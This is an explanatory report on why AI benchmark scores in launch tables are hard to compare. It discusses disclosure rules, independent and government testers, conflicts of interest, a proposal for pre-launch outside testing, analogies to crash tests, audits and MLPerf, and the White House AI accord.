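Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and the large-scale risks they might pose, such as serious cyberattacks. According to the International Network, an appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test is sound), external validity (its results hold outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat it).

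These requirements would improve individual evaluations without making them comparable. Two companies could each publish a repeatable test but use different harnesses and time limits. The public may also see little detail, because the full reports go to the EU's AI Office and the code calls for public summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks.

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest models. When the biggest of these companies release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe a benchmark or a list of settings. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a misleading chart of coding scores would rarely count as one.

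Both texts therefore call for disclosure about dangers, but neither requires a company to make the coding and mathematics scores in its launch table comparable with a rival's.

### Objections to fuller reports

Amironesei and Dunietz accept that more documentation can delay a launch, but add that good records sometimes speed up a release by helping staff find information. The nine facts should take little time to write down, since a tester has to choose a harness, a token limit and a number of attempts before starting. Repeat runs are more expensive. At $26.54 per task, which is what Fable 5.2 cost on Artificial Analysis' index, five runs of a 500-task benchmark would cost about $66,000. That is a lot for a university but not for a leading AI company. A single run with an honestly reported interval would still be useful.

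A developer may have good reason to withhold some details, because a prompt or harness may be commercially valuable and some testing methods could help people misuse a model. Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer share these details with an independent third party, which can then confirm publicly that the testing followed good practice. This would reassure readers about one model, but they still wouldn't know whether a rival was tested under the same conditions. Developers can usually keep a prompt secret and still publish the token limit, the number of attempts and whether both models used the same harness.

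Disclosure can also expose test questions, which may then end up in training data, though publishing only the settings doesn't create this problem. STREAM asks for an example question, but Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question is much less risky than publishing the whole test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, recommends keeping a large share of the questions private, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. Testers can describe how they made the private questions without releasing them.

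Detailed notes are worth publishing even if only a few specialists read them, as long as the main warning also appears beside the number. The Decoder could correct the claim about Gemini Ultra's MMLU result only because Google had published the details. But there is good evidence for the complaint that nobody reads footnotes, since the fine print behind that result, Grok 3's voted score and Meta's experimental Arena model did not prevent misunderstandings.

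Settings also go out of date. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that the more thorough a document is, the harder it is to keep current. This affects a long product description more than a dated record of one test, which remains accurate for that test. If the developer changes the model or its safeguards, it should publish a new record and keep the old one.

### Disclosure against standardisation

Disclosure lets an expert see when two scores came from different testing methods, while standardisation removes the difference by testing both models in the same way. On AutomationBench, for example, full disclosure would show whether Anthropic's and Meta's very different scores for Opus 5 came from different sets of tasks. But someone would still have to run Meta's Muse Spark on the private tasks behind Anthropic's figure to find out how it does on them.

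NIST (2026) launched a programme in July that lets developers volunteer models for testing on hidden data, with common measures and scoring. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a supervised exam, in which every model would answer secret questions in an identical sealed environment. After each round, the organisers would retire some of the questions and publish them for inspection.

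Identical conditions don't always suit every model equally, as Astra's poor results in Anthropic's Claude Code showed. ISED also warns that overly rigid rules can encourage developers to game them. As a compromise, the International Network recommends always grading different models' answers in the same way, but allowing different prompts and settings when the aim is to find the most each model can do.

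A developer could publish one score with the benchmark's official settings and another with its own preferred harness and prompts. A developer that published only the second score would have to label any comparison with a rival as unequal.

Neither approach works if companies report results on different tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, August 2026) looked at 12 organisations whose AI models the Indian government supports. Only one, Sarvam AI, had published results across several fields. Of the seven general benchmarks in the comparison, only three had scores for both an Indian model and a leading American or Chinese one.

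Agarwal and Jain point out that a country could look further behind than it is because its developers publish fewer results. Missing scores don't prove that its models are good, either. Agarwal and Jain recommend considering disclosure when judging publicly funded AI programmes. Governments could also make a small common set of tests a condition of funding, which would provide both scores to compare and settings to check.

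### What a headline number should carry

Most people will not open a table with nine facts for every score. In Reuel and colleagues' interviews, people who work on policy said they had little time to piece together technical details. The Evaluation Cards site therefore has a summary view with plain warnings, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Interviewees generally liked the site, but a systematic study of how well readers use it is still to come.

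A headline comparison between two models should answer four questions:

- What did the models have to do?
- Who ran each test, and when?
- Were the conditions the same?
- Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

For the invented models, that takes three sentences: "Model A fixed 71.5% of the bugs in a test that its developer ran in October 2026. Model B's developer reported 69% in September, using a different setup. These results don't show which model is better."

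A chart may have room only for "Different set-ups, gap within chance" under the two bars. If the mismatch is serious, it is better to leave out the rival's score, as Anthropic did when it re-ran OSWorld 2.0 on revised tasks. The harness, token limits and other details can go in a linked record. A journalist who copies only the first of the three sentences will still tell readers that the score comes from one test of bug-fixing, run by the company selling the model.

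## Deciding who should run the comparison

Even with full disclosure, most scores in a launch table would come from companies testing their own products. To find out which of two models does better, someone has to run both under comparable conditions. Developers, independent organisations and governments could each do this, and each has different strengths and conflicts of interest.

### What each kind of tester can do

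| Tester | Access before release | Money | Who picks the tests | Getting the best from each model | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab alone | Full, for its own models | Its own | The lab | Good for its own model, doubtful for rivals' | OpenAI discredited two benchmarks it had recommended |
| Labs with shared methods | Full, for their own models | Their own | The labs together | Each lab runs its own model | No record yet |
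| Epoch AI | Usually none | Grants and commissioned work | Epoch AI | Offers models two styles of editing tool | Corrected FrontierMath and re-ran old tests |
| Artificial Analysis | Sometimes | Subscriptions and commissioned work | Artificial Analysis | Tests several effort levels | Retests models and numbers its index versions |
| The Arena | Yes, including private variants | Investors and paid evaluations | Visitors, through their questions | The developer chooses what to submit | Changed its rules after Llama 4 |
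| ARC Prize | Sometimes, as with o3 | Donations | ARC Prize | Tests several effort levels | Held back an incomplete o3 score and retested |
| CAISI | By agreement with some companies | Taxpayers | CAISI | Uses developers' recommended settings | Updated the joint Kimi K3 assessment |
| UK AISI | By agreement with some companies | Taxpayers | UK AISI | Warns that it may underrate open models | Updated the joint Kimi K3 assessment |

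Developers are in the best position to show that a new model beats their own previous one, because they know how to run both and can do so before release. They are poorly placed to measure a rival's model, since they know it less well and have no incentive to show it at its best.

OpenAI's record on SWE-bench Verified shows that a lab can correct itself in public. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Eighteen months later, it published evidence that many of those 500 were flawed. It then audited SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, where it reports that leading models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

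OpenAI's first audit of the benchmark covered only problems that its own o3 model did not solve consistently. That selection helps find tests that reject correct answers, but is poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong ones. OpenAI also had a stake in the ranking, since a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had the highest score at the time. The evidence against the benchmark is strong regardless, but an outside auditor without that stake could have sampled from all 500 problems.

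If the labs agreed on shared methods, they could at least stop using different numbers of tasks (477, 489 or 500) for what looks like the same test. This would take very little effort and make their scores easier to compare, but readers would still have to trust each company to follow the rules when testing its own model.

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can rank many released models with one method, while labs have little reason to do this fairly. Their main handicap is that a lab's launch table is often in the news before they have finished testing. Government institutes can test a closed model with its safeguards switched off, which rival labs and ordinary customers cannot do. This makes the institutes the best judges of dangerous abilities such as hacking, but they test few models and rarely test the everyday work that most buyers care about.

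Outside testers also have to decide what to measure. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) reviews the fifth version of the Artificial Analysis index and the benchmarking industry around it. Lambert argues that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier, and that people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is.

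### A proposal for testing before launch

In spring 2026, the writer of OpenAI's post on SWE-bench Verified, which names only the company as its author, proposed taking launch scores out of the labs' hands. It would work like this:

1. At least a week before release, the company gives an outside tester access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and lists the benchmarks it wants run.
2. The tester runs them with a standard method. If the company prefers its own harness or tools, the tester runs those as well and reports both scores.
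3. The tester publishes the results on launch day, whatever they are.

Different testers could specialise in coding, biosecurity, cybersecurity or office work. Ideally, they would be nonprofits funded by companies, governments and donors, so that no single funder could shut one down. Companies would have no seats on their boards. Labs could also give the testers their internal benchmarks to run on rivals' models without publishing the questions.

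The proposal treats changes in method between releases as understandable. A team may plan ten runs, lose three to technical faults and report five because everyone else is ready to launch. An outside tester with a fixed method would be under less pressure to change it.

A week is probably enough time to run the tests. Claude Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes per task, so five runs of a 500-task benchmark would take about 1,830 hours one task at a time, or about 18 hours with 100 tasks running at once. Learning how to get the best results from an unfamiliar model could take much longer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A tester who did that with an agent would underrate it.

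A larger problem is that the company still chooses the benchmarks. It could run many privately and list only the ones it expects to win. A promise to publish every result wouldn't help, because the company would never send the tester the benchmarks it expects to lose. The tester should therefore run its own core set of benchmarks on every model and let the company add others.

A company could also submit several checkpoints and launch the one with the highest scores, which would bring back the problem of private variants on the Arena. Publishing the number of checkpoints would make this visible. The proposal acknowledges that it's also hard to verify that the checkpoint matches the model the public gets. The tester could repeat part of the test on the released model and withdraw the scores if the results were clearly different.

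Private questions are harder to protect if the checkpoint runs on the developer's computers, because testers have to send the questions there and the developer could keep them. A contract can forbid this, but an outsider would have trouble detecting a breach. Testers could use new questions for each launch or run the model on computers the developer doesn't control, though the developer may be reluctant to let an unreleased model leave its systems.

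Until such testers exist, the author suggests that labs agree on methods for public benchmarks and sign a joint report with scores for current and older models. This seems the easiest part to adopt, since no lab would have to share an unreleased model. It would also make old scores comparable.

### Crash tests, audits and computing benchmarks

The proposal's main precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers don't have to take part, and at first they complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Carmakers now value good ratings because they help sell cars. Euro NCAP periodically changes its tests and makes clear that ratings from different periods aren't comparable.

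Several things make cars easier to test than AI models:

- Carmakers can know exactly how a crash test works and still have to build a safer car to pass it. An AI developer that knows the questions can train its model on the answers.
- A tester can buy a car from a dealer and know that it's the one customers drive. A company can change an online model without changing its name.
- Crash tests measure injuries that everyone wants to avoid, but people disagree about which abilities make one AI model better than another.
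- A car stays on sale for years. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after about two months.

Carmakers can also design for a particular test, so the first difference is one of degree. Euro NCAP's star system would still carry over well to AI. Many cars can earn five stars, and AI testers could likewise put models in broad tiers when their scores are too close to rank, instead of naming a winner by half a point.

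Financial auditing is a less direct model. The United States developed common accounting rules after the Great Depression exposed misleading company accounts. In 2002, after later scandals, it created a board to oversee auditors. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts follow the rules but doesn't rank the company against its competitors. An AI auditor could similarly confirm that a lab ran five trials with the harness it named, but the lab's score would be comparable with a rival's only if both labs had followed the same rules.

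AI has no equivalent of those accounting rules, and evaluation methods may change too quickly for one to form. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. Financial auditing also has an old conflict of interest, since companies pay the firms that check their accounts. The oversight board exists partly because competition for clients did not keep auditors strict.

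The closest precedent is MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that includes chip makers, runs MLPerf and publishes the results in two divisions. In the closed division, everyone runs an equivalent version of the same model and must reach the same accuracy, so a faster time reflects better hardware or software. In the open division, entrants may change the model. The separate divisions let readers distinguish what a company achieves under fixed rules from what it achieves with its own methods.

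MLPerf also separates systems that customers can get now from previews and research systems. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's December 2024 score for o3 would have carried a "preview" label. Entrants review one another's results before publication, and they have a motive to find mistakes. MLPerf is good evidence that competitors can run a common benchmark together without a neutral tester.

MLPerf is an imperfect analogy because its closed division fixes the model and compares the machines, while a comparison between AI labs has to fix everything except the model. Someone must choose the harness, and on *ShellBench*, whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher depended on that choice. A report of a fixed-rule score should therefore name the harness, and a close result should be checked in a second one.

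### How neutral the outsiders are

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath is the best-known case of an undisclosed interest. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3's record score on the benchmark. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. It also admitted that it should have been more open.

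Four months later, Epoch AI published a score for the released o3 that was far below the one OpenAI had announced, which counts against the idea that OpenAI had bought a favourable tester. But the funding could have made the comparison unequal even if Epoch AI ran every test honestly. A company that can read the problems learns what kind of mathematics to work on, even if it never trains on them, and OpenAI's competitors didn't have that advantage.

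Commercial testers have a reason to keep their customers happy. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private benchmarking, including to companies in the industry it covers, though its founders have said that nobody pays to appear on the public leaderboard. The Arena sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. Both also have a reason to protect their reputations, since few people would pay for a ranking if companies could buy a better place in it. Artificial Analysis has published embarrassing results for large companies, such as a low score for Microsoft's hosted version of gpt-oss-120b. If each tester listed its largest customers, readers could judge the risk of bias.

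A tester with no financial ties can still favour some models by accident. Wohnig and colleagues object that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that a chosen group of models had failed, which put those models at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each solve half of a large pool of questions, independently of each other. If the makers discard every question that A solves, A scores 0% on the rest and B scores about 50%, although the two models are equally good.

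Wohnig and colleagues also warn that a private benchmark gives its curator control over access, updates and scoring. They propose spreading that power across a network of people who write tests and review one another's. Each would publish a digital fingerprint of their questions beforehand, so nobody could change them unnoticed, and developers would pay only for the computing. This would make it harder for one funder to influence the results. The network would need enough qualified volunteers or paid reviewers to keep writing difficult questions, and so far it exists only as a prototype.

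Governments have their own interests. In an August 2026 letter published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna describes a chaotic year at CAISI. The administration removed its new head, Collin Burns, in April after four days, and Khanna writes that many people blamed hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, which the letter calls a resignation in one place and an ousting in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head.

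Khanna also cites press reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies and was blocked from publishing assessments of models. These aren't established findings, since Khanna is an opposition politician and was asking the Commerce Department to explain the reports. If the reports are accurate, the actions they describe matter more for comparisons than the changes of director, because a government that publishes some assessments and blocks others can create a misleading picture from accurate results, just as a lab can by choosing which rows to include in its launch table.

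The dispute over Burns also suggests that CAISI would struggle to referee among American labs. A poor score for Anthropic would look political even if the test was fair. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance for its DeepSeek evaluation, which was a good safeguard, and it could also commit to a publication date. Testing jointly with the UK AISI helps too, because a second government then knows the results. But the UK AISI needs companies to cooperate to get early access, so it isn't entirely free of pressure either.

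Every tester has some interest in the outcome, so agreement between testers with different interests is better evidence than any one tester's claim to be neutral. For example, CAISI and Epoch AI reached similar estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should have: internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

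The accord originally had no dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to these:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

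The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The commitments are voluntary, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce them. Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

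The accord says controls should "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model, as quoted by Duball, and the risks it names include cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An outside auditor might therefore examine whether a company's hacking tests are good enough to detect a dangerous model. But these accounts of the accord describe no requirement that a company publish benchmark scores, let an outsider measure them, or test rivals' models in the same way as its own. A lab could meet every deadline and still publish a launch table with unequal comparisons. The accord also covers no Chinese developer, so it would not affect comparisons like those made with Kimi K3.

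The accord may not make safety audits comparable. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't. The gap Desai describes is real, though both articles come from people in the auditing business, who would benefit from rules that favour established firms.

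Some companies have gone further than the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit, access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The same rule would be sensible for benchmark testers, though it could be hard to apply to a firm whose largest customers are AI labs.

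Funding remains a problem for independent evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it stands to gain when they trust the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators and no standard for what they should see or how they should report it.

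These programmes concern safety, as does most of the outside testing that labs already arrange. OpenAI lists independent tests of risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of its methods, and trials by subject experts. A report that "independent evaluators tested the model" therefore does not imply that they checked its coding score.

### Using purchasing rules

Large customers could get comparable scores without waiting for a law or a new agreement. A government department or a bank could refuse to sign a major AI contract until an outside group had tested the product. Many large buyers already do their own tests, so a shared one could save them and the sellers some work. The spring proposal describes this as more effective than hoping that one company will volunteer and embarrass the rest into following.

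A good purchasing rule would name the tester, the benchmark version and the limits on time and cost, and require results for the exact product on offer. It would also set a minimum score on tasks like the buyer's own instead of requiring first place. Accepting only the top-ranked model gives sellers a strong reason to train for the test, and the difference between first and third place may be chance.

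The buyer should also pay the tester. This would avoid the conflict of interest that financial auditors have because the companies they audit pay them. It would also address Desai's concern that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers. Repeated runs of a long benchmark can cost about $66,000, which is little compared with a large government contract but too much for a small town choosing an AI office assistant. Small buyers could share the cost of one test or reuse results that a larger buyer has published.

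Purchasing rules have less influence over companies that aren't trying to win the contract. An American agency that won't buy Chinese models can't use its budget to make Moonshot cooperate. It doesn't need the developer's cooperation to test open-weight models, because a tester can download and run them without permission.
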